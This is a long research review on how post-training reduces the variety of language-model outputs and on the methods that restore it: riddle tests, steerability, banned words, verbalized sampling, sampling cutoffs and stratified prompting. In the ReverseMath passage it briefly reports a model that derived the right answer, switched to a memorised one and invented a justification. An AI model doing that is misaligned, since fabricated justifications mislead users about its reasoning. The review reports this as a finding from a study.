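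GPT-4.1 mini judged the more uniform stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The base model is easy to beat, because it was never trained to follow requests. GPT-4.1 mini may also favor Instruct's stories, because it is closely related to one of the models that wrote Instruct's fine-tuning answers. However, Think won just as often, and its fine-tuning answers came from other companies' models. The improvement is probably real, but the comparison can't show that it required the loss of variety.

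### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

Some of the variety that training removes is just wrong answers. If a base model gives eight right answers to a sum and eight different wrong ones, training it to be right every time will make its answers more alike. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks where software can check the answers, and measured diversity both over all 16 answers and over only the correct ones.

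On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, diversity over all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for Think. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. Correct answers therefore account for 70% of the drop (0.085 of 0.121).

Karouzos and colleagues estimate this share at 57% to 64% for maths, 83% for instructions with checkable constraints, 38% for one set of programming tasks (MBPP) and under 10% for another (HumanEval). Subtracting their published averages, as in the GSM8K example, instead gives nearly two thirds for MBPP, so the order of the tasks is more reliable than the exact shares. The HumanEval figure is especially weak because the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, which leaves at most 23 problems for the comparison.

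Losing variety among correct answers is a practical disadvantage, because developers often sample a model several times and take the most common answer. Two versions of OLMo 3 each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. Taking a majority vote over 16 attempts added 15 percentage points for the RL-Zero version and 7 for a Think model with its reasoning switched off. The RL-Zero version's correct answers were about twice as varied as the Think model's.

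No program can mark a story as correct, so the same method can't show how many of the base model's 6.9 distinct stories were worth having.

### Switching off the reasoning

Think models, which reason before they answer, might give similar answers because their reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model went straight to its answer. Accuracy dropped by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, but answers to maths and programming tasks did not become more varied overall. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that suppressing the reasoning recovers no diversity on any task.

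Their detailed results don't support that last claim. On summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose on both sets of news summaries. But the summaries got much worse. The judge preferred the Reddit summaries to human-written references in 12.5% of cases, down from 38.2%, so some of the regained variety may come from summaries that are bad in different ways. Stories became slightly more varied (from 0.199 to 0.245) and remained almost as good.

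### Why reinforcement learning alone kept 93%

RL-Zero's result is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety, because in most versions the training changed little else either. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems, the RL-Zero versions between 50% and 61%, and Think 93%. The RL-Zero versions' stories were about as varied as the base model's and won about half of the comparisons with them, as expected, since no reward concerned stories. In one version, however, longer training on code raised success on HumanEval from 2% to 67%, and the programs were still as varied overall as the base model's.

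*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training that rewards only correct final answers reduced the variety of a model's answers. It compares the model in training with the original model, sampled the same number of times on the same questions. The model in training solved new questions faster at first but ended up solving fewer. It also gave fewer distinct answers to questions it had not yet solved. None of its answers to those questions had earned a reward, so the narrowing must have spread from other questions.

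When reinforcement learning followed the other training stages, its effect on diversity depended on the model line and the task. It slightly increased Think's diversity on average, but on GSM8K it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

### Fine-tuning towards the variety of its data

The large losses at supervised fine-tuning could suggest that imitating examples always makes a model more uniform. Skobelev and colleagues, who compare how often two answers coincide for models and for people, found otherwise. They fine-tuned four small models on human answers to three large opinion surveys. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model and survey. In a separate experiment they fine-tuned the same models on programs that people had written:

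| Model | Ratio before fine-tuning | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 |

The same method made one model's programs much more varied and two models' programs more alike, and in each case the ratio moved towards 1.

Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for assigning high probability to the examples, which reduces the KL divergence from the data's distribution p to the model's distribution q. If C is the probability that two independent answers coincide, Skobelev and colleagues prove that

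|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

With a divergence of 0.01, for example, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. That limit is useful for a survey answer, but in a long text the divergence adds up over all the tokens. Once it exceeds 1, the limit is useless, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The proof therefore does not guarantee that a model fine-tuned on varied stories will write equally varied ones.

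Fine-tuning on too few examples can reduce variety further. Suppose people answer yes and no equally often, so two answers match 50% of the time. With small samples, one fine-tuned model might say yes 60% of the time and another 40%. The models are right on average, but within each one, two answers match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. On one survey, Qwen3.5 2B began with a nearly perfect ratio of 0.99. Small amounts of fine-tuning raised it to as much as 2.22 before more data brought it back down.

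### How varied were the examples?

These results are compatible with the losses in OLMo 3 if fine-tuning makes a model's output more like its training examples. The survey data contained many people's answers to each question, whereas Think learned from the answers of two models. The best evidence for this explanation is the Instruct line, where supervised fine-tuning on the broader mix of sources restored some of the variety that it had removed from Think. It started from a Think model with 38% of the base model's diversity and raised the figure to 62%.

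The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Instruct's data also left out the reasoning traces and added examples of calling software functions, and a further round of training may weaken patterns learned in the previous one. The study did not measure how varied the answers in either dataset were. Three GPT models from one company may give less varied answers than two models from different companies. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same prompts, with answers from one, two or ten teachers.

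Instruct lost its advantage when DPO and reinforcement learning took it down to 34%. Skobelev and colleagues explain why better data may not prevent this. If the preference objective favours a narrower distribution of answers than people give, more data will only bring the model closer to that distribution.

Training on human examples doesn't guarantee human variety either. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* describes training models on human-written teaching material, both by supervised fine-tuning and by DPO with the human texts as the preferred answers. This generally did little to increase the variety of teaching approaches. Fine-tuning on essay feedback did broaden the kinds of comment, but it overshot the human mix, with questions in 41.5% of the model's comments and 27% of the human ones it learned from. Within each kind of comment, the vocabulary became more repetitive, the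 reverse of what happened to OLMo 3's stories. The feedback dataset was fairly small, so the model may have had too few examples.

### Teachers that several models share

If different developers fine-tune on answers from the same few models, their models could pick up the same defaults, which would help explain why models from separate companies give such similar answers. For example, OLMo 3, an open model family, was trained on answers from models by Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. A model trained this way could then pass those defaults on to models trained on its answers.

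The case for shared teachers is so far circumstantial. Karouzos and colleagues measured how similar each model's answers were to one another, not whether different models gave the same answers. OLMo 3's data also complicates the case, because the story words that Hamilton and Mimno found overused, such as "lighthouse", are rare in it. If the teachers passed these words on, the student must have amplified them. This could be because most stories in the data answer specific requests, and the few that answer an open request may be much more alike.

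An experiment with two base models from different companies and two teachers could settle the question. Researchers would fine-tune a separate copy of each base model on each teacher's answers to the same prompts, then ask all four copies for a story. If shared teachers cause shared defaults, copies with the same teacher should write more similar stories than copies with the same base model.

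## When language models return to the familiar answer despite instructions

Karouzos and colleagues measured what models write when the prompt leaves the choice open. A user who doesn't want a river metaphor can ask for a different one, so it also matters whether post-training makes models worse at following such requests. Dierking and colleagues tested this with cultural values, which are easier to score than metaphors because each answer clearly belongs to one of two sides.

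### Training a model towards one side

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions between opposite ends of six cultural dimensions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each dimension, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model to choose one end and another copy to choose the other, making 12 copies per model. They excluded all the questions about work and family from training, along with a third of the rest, and tested the copies on these at intervals. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1.

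| Share of held-out questions | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions towards both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first figure is 50% by construction, because the copies come in pairs with opposite targets.

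Dierking and colleagues call the change in the first row default collapse and the one in the second steerability loss. When they trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting. With a strong KL penalty (β = 2), the model still followed instructions towards both sides on more than 80% of questions. With a weak one (β = 0.05), it did so on fewer than 25%. A developer can therefore give a model a very strong default and keep most of its steerability.

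Training can produce a strong default even when the preference labels disagree. In the RLHF runs with the weakest KL penalty, the models chose the trained side 92% of the time when every label favoured it, 93% when three quarters did, and 70% when 55% did.

The multiple-choice results exaggerate how much steerability the models lose in ordinary writing. The researchers also removed the two options and asked Llama 3.1 to answer in its own words. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested side. When the prompt asked for the side that training had opposed, the average fell only from 6.28 to 5.12, so the fine-tuned copies could still argue for a position they almost never chose in the multiple-choice test.

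### Failure to recognise or refusal to comply

Dierking and colleagues found that when the models failed to follow an instruction, they usually also failed the recognition test, which requires only identifying the answer that expresses the requested view. By the end of training, the Llama copies recognised the right answers to 11% of questions and followed instructions on 0.9%, so they recognised the right answers in only about a tenth of the failures.

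The researchers then trained the collapsed copies on recognition questions alone. This restored steerability to 95%, while the default mostly stayed on the trained side. In free text, the average rating for following instructions rose to 6.63, slightly higher than before any training. That average excludes malformed answers, and some copies now gave many of them.

This is good evidence that steerability can recover while the default remains, but weaker evidence that recognition was the missing ability. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so training on one could directly teach the other. A copy that has learned to pick the same side whenever it sees the two options would also do so in the recognition test, and would fail even if it could tell the sides apart. The free-text results suggest that this happened to some extent.

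A second experiment on survey questions also weakens the case for a link between recognition and steerability. Before fine-tuning, the model recognised which answers matched two political groups on only 13% of questions, yet it followed instructions on 46%. Fine-tuning it towards one group raised recognition to 33% but lowered steerability, the rate at which it followed instructions, to 31%. If steerability depended mainly on recognition, it should not have fallen as recognition rose.

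### How far values can stand for style

The loss of steerability spread to topics that were absent from training and, more weakly, to free text. Training a model towards one style could plausibly have a similar effect. For example, a model trained to always write about rivers might become worse at writing about anything else. But these copies learned only to favour one side, whereas commercial post-training also rewards models for following instructions. Style also differs from value questions because a metaphor has countless alternatives rather than one, and because a model has to follow a style instruction in every sentence rather than in a single decision.

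A closer test would be to fine-tune several copies of a model, each on answers that use a different stock metaphor, and then ask each copy to use the other metaphors. The study shows that one-sided training can reduce steerability, but without such a test, it doesn't show that this explains any particular verbal habit.

### Familiar quotations and riddles with a change

Some instructions make the familiar answer wrong. The Memo Trap task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) asks for a quotation that ends in a specified word. One prompt specifies "heavy" and begins the quotation with "Absence makes the heart grow", so the usual ending, "fonder", is wrong. In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as the models got larger. The scoring compared only the two endings, so a model that would have written "fonder" and then continued to "heavy" would have been marked wrong.

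In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to newer models. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In their altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, so the calendar alone explains it. They wrote 30 such pairs and gave each riddle ten times to nine models, all with extended reasoning switched off. Another language model judged the answers, and it also accepted unexpected ones that made logical sense.

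On average, the models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they answered as if the trick were still there. A group of 100 people showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. The people mostly gave the plain answer to the altered riddles even though they read the same question, "How is this possible?", which invites a search for a trick when asked about an ordinary event.

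To see which riddles the models had memorised, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each original and asked for the rest. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Genuine riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Originals completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
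| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that the models may be retrieving answers rather than reasoning. Retrieval fits the results within each model, but it doesn't explain the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had memorised the same share of the riddles. Something other than memorisation determines whether a model checks the memorised answer against the question.

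Earlier tests with longer puzzles found the same weakness. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variations of 25 classic puzzles. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variations, often repeating the stock solution. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared trivial versions of famous puzzles with problems that had the same logic but a different description. Models failed on the trivial versions even when they could solve the other problems, so the difficulty came from the resemblance to a famous puzzle, not from the logic.

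The Monty Hall problem is another example. A contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens a different door with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a variant in which switching is the wrong choice, but several models still recommended switching.

A model can work out the right answer and then replace it with a familiar one. *ReverseMath* (2026) tests models on maths problems rewritten to ask for a different quantity. In one case, a model correctly derived −1, then changed it to 20, the answer to the original problem, and made up a justification. Models returned to the original answer more often on older problem sets, which they have probably seen more often in training. This supports the idea that familiarity causes some of the errors.

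### Information in the prompt against learned knowledge

Researchers usually study this conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in training by testing facts. For example, they give a model a passage stating that the capital of France is Lyon, then ask for the capital. The model can copy the answer from the prompt or recall the one it learned. When a prompt triggers both copying and recall, the model's answer depends partly on how well known the fact is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a fact's popularity reduced the odds of following the prompt by 31% to 40%.

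Each layer of the network adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward networks then process each token separately. Early studies looked for individual parts that favour one source and found "context heads", which promote the prompt's answer, and "memory heads", which promote the learned one. *IRCAN* (2024) instead identified neurons that respond to the prompt and increased their weight, and its tests included Memo Trap quotations. But single parts are unreliable controls because the heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes in reviewing this work.

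Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, adjusted the residual stream as a whole. They ran many questions with and without a contradicting passage and averaged the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. They did this at the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. Subtracting the average with the passage from the average without it gives a direction v. When the model answers a new question, the software changes the residual stream h at that point to

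h′ = h + αv

A positive α moves the model towards what it learned, and a negative α moves it towards the prompt. The table gives the results on NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with passages that contain a false answer. The remaining responses contained both answers or neither.

| Model | Gives the learned answer, before and after steering towards it | Gives the prompt's answer, before and after steering towards it |
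|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% → 57% | 49% → 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% → 55% | 37% → 56% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33% → 81% | 53% → 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% → 59% | 46% → 60% |

Steering works in both directions, but even when steered towards the prompt, the models gave only the prompt's answer at most 65% of the time. Stronger evidence in the prompt helped more. At the highest of four levels, Llama gave the prompt's answer 73.5% of the time without steering.

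It is unclear whether copying or recall is easier to induce. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) states in its subtitle that copying is easier, but three of the four models in the table moved further towards recall. The two studies use different methods, so their results do not strictly contradict each other.

These experiments may explain only part of why a model falls back on stock phrases. When a passage contains a false statement, the learned answer is usually better, but a proverb with a new ending doesn't misinform anyone. However, Lou and colleagues report that the direction they derived from factual conflicts also helped models follow explicit rules, which suggests a shared mechanism. It also implies that the same adjustment that makes a model follow an unusual request makes it more likely to accept a false statement.

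Post-training may affect whether a model follows the prompt or its memorised facts. Dierking and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goyal and colleagues, which found that when the two conflicted, models' reliance on the prompt first rose and then fell during instruction fine-tuning.

### Telling a model not to use a word

Many users try to remove a verbal habit by forbidding it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested the simplest case on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each of 2,500 prompts had one expected word as its answer, such as "beans" after "Spill the". Rana measured the probability P₀ of that word, then added an instruction not to use it and drew 16 answers per prompt. The chance of a violation followed

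p = 1 / (1 + e^−(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀))

If the model would otherwise use the word half the time (P₀ = 0.5), the formula gives a 17% chance that it breaks the rule. In the data, the violation rate rose from 5% when P₀ was below 0.2 to 44% when P₀ was at least 0.8.

Rana then compared prompts where the instruction worked with prompts where it failed. Among those with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the expected word had a probability of about 0.93 before the instruction in both groups. The instruction reduced it to 0.22 in the successes but only to 0.86 in the failures. The groups diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the feed-forward networks favoured the forbidden word more strongly in the failures. The model's attention to the instruction was almost the same in both groups, so overlooking the words "Do not" does not explain the failures. When Rana replaced the activity in these late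 layers with activity from runs without the instruction, the word's probability rose in the successes, which confirms that these layers carry the instruction's effect.

The experiment is harder than most real requests. A model that has to complete "Spill the" with one word has no good alternative to "beans", whereas a writer can easily replace "delve" with "look". However, a long text gives a model more chances to break the rule. If it has 20 chances to use a banned word and a 5% chance of using it each time, it will use the word at least once in 64% of texts.

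Bans can still hold over a whole story. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 favourite names, the names nearly disappeared, though other names partly replaced them. Names may be an easy case because a model chooses them only a few times per story. None of these experiments banned em dashes or a construction such as "not just X but Y". Both can appear in any sentence, and the construction has no fixed wording to avoid.

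A ban can weaken when other text separates the instruction from the answer. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) placed different kinds of filler after an instruction not to mention something. The forbidden concept became more accessible immediately after the instruction, and more so when the filler was longer or on a related subject, but repetition helped the model suppress it. This suggests that an instruction at the top of a long conversation may lose force, although the test measures how readily the concept comes up after filler, not how often it appears in a long text the model writes itself.

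### Whether naming the word makes it likelier

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, and Mann and colleagues describe a similar effect in language models. The effect appeared in Rana's data but was uncommon. Telling the model not to use a word raised that word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model used it anyway and 13% of the cases where it complied, most often when the word had been unlikely to begin with. Banning a word that the model seldom uses could therefore introduce it, but most violations happened because the instruction did not lower a high probability enough.

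The effect can be much larger when the unwanted text is already in the conversation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that use software tools and repeat a command they have just seen fail. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, and explicitly forbidding the command by name made repetition slightly more likely. Replacing the command with a description of what went wrong reduced the log-probability of repeating it by 13.2 on average, equivalent to dividing the probability by about 550,000. When set to always choose the most likely token, the models then stopped repeating the exact command.

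The same problem may arise when a user quotes a bad sentence and asks for "nothing like this," but the study concerns exact commands and small models. A stock phrase can return in many wordings, and a capable model may use the quoted example to understand what the user dislikes.

### More capable models and reasoning

Greater capability does not by itself stop a model from falling back on the familiar answer. In the riddle experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of the genuine riddles than any other model, but fewer of the altered ones. *MedEinst* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine. It alters typical cases so that the usual diagnosis is wrong, and finds no meaningful relationship between a model's size and its resistance to the trap. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than weaker models at ordinary diagnosis but fell into the trap more often, in 60.9% of cases. A model that has learned the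 standard pattern better has more to override, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86% on the altered riddles shows that a model can learn the originals well and still respond correctly to the change.

Reasoning before answering helps more consistently. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* found that models without active step-by-step reasoning did worst on disguised versions of classic probability paradoxes. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models clearly outperformed ordinary ones on variations of simple problems, though their scores still fluctuated strongly between versions of equal difficulty. In 2025, some reasoning models also failed on the trivial versions of famous puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning in the riddle experiment, so it cannot show how much reasoning would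 have helped them. Repeating the 30 pairs with reasoning switched on, and with the strongest models of late 2026, would be an easy way to find out.

Failure on altered problems is thus the most likely to have faded, because a model that works through the facts may find that the old answer no longer fits. The evidence on banned words is too old to show whether that failure persists. Rana's model dates from 2024 and has 7 billion parameters, and a reasoning model could check a draft for a forbidden word before answering. Dierking and colleagues found loss of steerability in Gemma 4, a 2026 model, so it is not limited to older models, but they produced it deliberately with one-sided training. It is unclear how much of it remains in a commercial model that has also learned to follow instructions.

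## Prompting and sampling methods that move models off their defaults

Someone who wants a fresh joke about coffee often has no particular joke in mind and no word to ban. They can ask for several jokes at once, make the model's word choices more random, or have software request a different kind of joke each time. These methods don't change the model's weights, and most work on models that only the developer can retrain.

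### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. An example prompt in *Verbalized Sampling* reads "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee."

The argument for the method begins with an extreme case, a model that always returns its most probable output. If the prompt asks for one joke, the model returns the most typical joke every time. If the prompt asks for five, the most probable output is a list of five different jokes, and picking one at random gives each a 20% chance. If the model also states a probability for each joke, software can pick in proportion to those probabilities, so that common jokes come up more often than rare ones, as they would from the base model.

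Zhang and colleagues prove that a list of answers with probabilities can match the base model's distribution exactly, by constructing a list of every possible answer with its correct probability. The proof doesn't show that a trained model will write such a list, and a fully collapsed model would still give everyone who asked for five jokes the same five.

The researchers tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 answers per prompt from each model. Diversity is the semantic diversity score as a percentage, and another language model graded quality out of 100.

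| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities | Reasoning, then list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories, diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Jokes, diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| Poems, quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 64.7 |
| Stories, quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Jokes, quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

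Answers requested as a list with a probability for each were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as answers requested one at a time. Asking for a list without probabilities produced 59% of that gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes.

Average quality changed little, but individual models differed. The score for GPT-4.1 mini's poems fell from 61.1 to 56.5, while the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 60.6 to 69.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged all the poems, including its own. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. On 300 factual questions, the models' top answer was correct 32.9% of the time with verbalized sampling and 31.0% without it.

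The researchers also tested Tulu 3, an open model family with versions released from several stages of post-training. Verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. They reported this as a 182.6% improvement over a direct request, which implies that a direct request retained about 24% of that diversity.

### Do the probabilities help?

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for a plain list, or worse. Their score is the total quality of all the distinct answers, as a share of the total for 200 distinct answers of top quality. The table shows the results for 50 answers to each of 92 open-ended questions.

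| Request | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List every answer you can think of | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, with probabilities | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| System prompt based on verbalized sampling, without probabilities | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| The same, with probabilities | 9.1% | 7.3% |

For GPT-4o, the wording of the request mattered more than the probabilities. Both models date from 2024, so stronger models could benefit more, as they did in the earlier tests. Even in those tests, verbalized sampling sometimes had only a small advantage over a plain list. On questions with a known set of answers, such as naming a US state, it found 67% of the answers on average, compared with 64% for a plain list.

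Asking for a long list of answers can increase variety but lower quality. Liu and colleagues used a randomly chosen model for each question and got 13.7 distinct answers out of 50 when they asked for one at a time, and 27.8 when they asked for as many as possible. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and later answers in a list tended to be worse. On another set of questions, listed answers were about a third as long as those requested one at a time. Requesting a single answer may therefore work better for someone who doesn't need several.

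Using several models can also help. The best single model scored 23.8%, and choosing the best of 18 models for each question would have raised the score to 33.0%. A trained program that predicted which model to use reached 26.3%, but took two to three times as long per question. The best single model was OLMo 2 1B, one of the smallest, which produced many distinct answers of low average quality.

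### What the stated probabilities mean

When a model gives a probability for a joke, it generates the number by predicting tokens, as it does the joke, rather than looking up how likely it was to tell that joke. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, it said California 95 times out of 100. When they asked for all the states with probabilities, the stated probabilities were much closer to how often each state appears in a collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence from those frequencies was 0.150 for the stated probabilities, 0.438 for a plain list, which gives every state the same weight, and 0.759 for direct answers.

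For US states, the numbers partly reflect how common each answer is in text. They do not measure the answer's quality or the chance that the model would choose it on its own. It is unclear whether they reflect something similar for jokes, since the researchers call the state experiment a proof of concept on a toy task.

The probabilities a model gives for its answers can be useful even when they are inaccurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more varied answers as the prompt asked for lower probabilities, such as below 0.1 or below 0.01. Such a limit can work simply as an instruction to be less typical. But someone who always picks the answer with the highest listed probability may get the usual joke again.

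### Temperature, top-p and min-p

Temperature, top-p and the newer min-p all work on the probabilities of single tokens. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability.

Suppose that after "Time is a", a model assigns 80% to "river", 11% to "thief", 4% to "weaver", and 0.1% to each of 50 other words that make no sense here. The table shows how these probabilities change at a temperature of 2, with and without a cutoff.

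| Setting | River | Thief | Weaver | 50 unsuitable words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 80% | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Temperature 2 | 30% | 11% | 7% | 53% |
| Temperature 2, top-p 0.9 | 33% | 12% | 7% | 48% |
| Temperature 2, min-p 0.1 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 0% |

Raising the temperature lowers the probability of "river" from 80% to 30%, but nearly all of those 50 percentage points go to the 50 unsuitable words. Top-p sampling with a 90% threshold still keeps 41 of them. Min-p sampling with a threshold of a tenth of the top word's probability keeps only words with at least 3%, so it removes all the unsuitable words, which have about 1% each. This works well here because every suitable word is more likely than the unsuitable ones. If "candle" were as unlikely as they are, min-p would remove it too.

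Added randomness also tends to change the wording more readily than the idea. A model may settle on a metaphor in one or two tokens but make dozens of choices about how to phrase it. Suppose it chooses a river metaphor over a thief metaphor 98% of the time, then makes 30 choices between two phrasings, each with a 60:40 split. Two answers will match in all 30 phrasings only about three times in a billion, but 96% of pairs will use the same metaphor. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the thief metaphor's share from 2% to only 7%.

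In *SimpleStrat*, Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues (2024) saw a similar problem when they asked GPT-4o to name one of the Great Lakes. Even at a temperature of 1.5, it strongly favored Lake Erie. In 100 answers, it named Lake Huron once and Lake Ontario never.

Jiang and colleagues tried only one sampling method, min-p, before they called for changes to training. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, there is no good evidence that min-p increases variety. Its developers had collected human ratings, but an earlier reanalysis found that they had left out a third of the scores. With all the scores included, min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. A second set of ratings from the same developers showed no advantage either.

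### Why cutoffs lose good answers

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, identify two problems that limit every method of this kind. Models do not reliably rank suitable tokens above unsuitable ones (a failure of order calibration), and they concentrate probability on a few of the suitable tokens (a failure of shape calibration). In the example above, "river", "thief" and "weaver" rank above the nonsense, so only the shape is wrong. Putting "candle" among the unsuitable words would make the order wrong too.

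To measure how well models rank suitable next tokens above unsuitable ones, the researchers stopped a model partway through an answer and tried many next tokens. The model completed each version with its most likely words, and a second model judged whether the result made sense. When Qwen3.5-35B wrote a story, suitable and unsuitable tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so a strict cutoff lost many suitable tokens and a loose one let in many unsuitable ones. Larger models ranked tokens slightly better on average, but not consistently.

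A sampling cutoff that discards a small share of the valid continuations at each step can rule out most of the possible long answers. If it keeps 80% of them at each of ten steps, only about 11% of the complete answers remain possible. A general version of this result has been proved for any rule that keeps the top-ranked tokens and discards the rest.

They also built a filter that allowed only tokens judged suitable, and applied it to just the first two tokens of each answer. The resulting answers had an average semantic diversity of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best setting of top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens), 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. These scores varied widely, by 0.12 to 0.15 around each average. The filter is impractical for everyday use because it has to complete and judge an answer for every candidate token, but it shows that the model had good alternatives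 that the usual cutoffs missed.

The problem is smaller on some tasks, such as naming a random US state. With Llama 3.1 8B, a sampling rule given only the number of valid next tokens could produce every state equally often and without errors. The model already ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, but ordinary cutoffs did not fall where the valid tokens ended.

### Changing the prompt

These limits apply to sampling from a given prompt. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities, and can turn a good but unlikely answer into the most likely one.

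Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about" a topic on 15 models and 12 topics. One asked for a creative metaphor, and another told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. The most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. With this prompt, the effective number of independent directions in which the metaphors' embeddings varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models.

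The ideas changed less than those figures suggest. Another language model labelled the main idea of each answer. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers the model could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those answers may have contained new ideas that went uncounted, or some may have been harder to understand. The study did not measure quality. These prompts weakened the default, but there is no clear evidence that they produced many new ideas.

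Stratified prompting makes the change of idea more deliberate. The method of Wong and colleagues has three steps:

1. The model names ways of dividing up the possible answers. For US states, it might suggest east or west of the Mississippi, and north or south of the Missouri Compromise line.
2. It estimates what share of the answers falls on each side.
3. Software picks a side of each division at random, in proportion to those shares, and adds the result to the prompt.

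If the model estimates that half the states are in the east and 40% in the south, the software prompts it for a south-eastern state 20% of the time. California is not a correct answer to that prompt, however likely the model is to name it by default. For a metaphor about time, the divisions might be natural or man-made, and friendly or hostile.

On a hand-picked set of questions, *SimpleStrat* raised the share of valid answers that GPT-4o found in 100 attempts by about 20 percentage points. On questions generated from Wikidata, a database of facts, the gain was at most 5 points. Later conference slides report up to five times the coverage. They also report that story outlines written at a temperature of 0, where variety can only come from the prompts, were about as varied as ordinary ones written at a temperature of 1.

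The first two steps add computation, but software can save their results and reuse them for the same prompt. The method depends on the model choosing sensible divisions, and the model can still produce one option too often within each part. String Seed of Thought, one of the methods listed in *Forty Shades of Blue*, also brings in randomness from elsewhere, using random strings.

### Suppressing overused phrases

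Software can also lower the probability of particular words as the model writes. Subtracting 3 from a token's logit divides its odds by about 20, and subtracting a very large number rules it out. This works even when the model fails to follow an instruction in the prompt to avoid those words.

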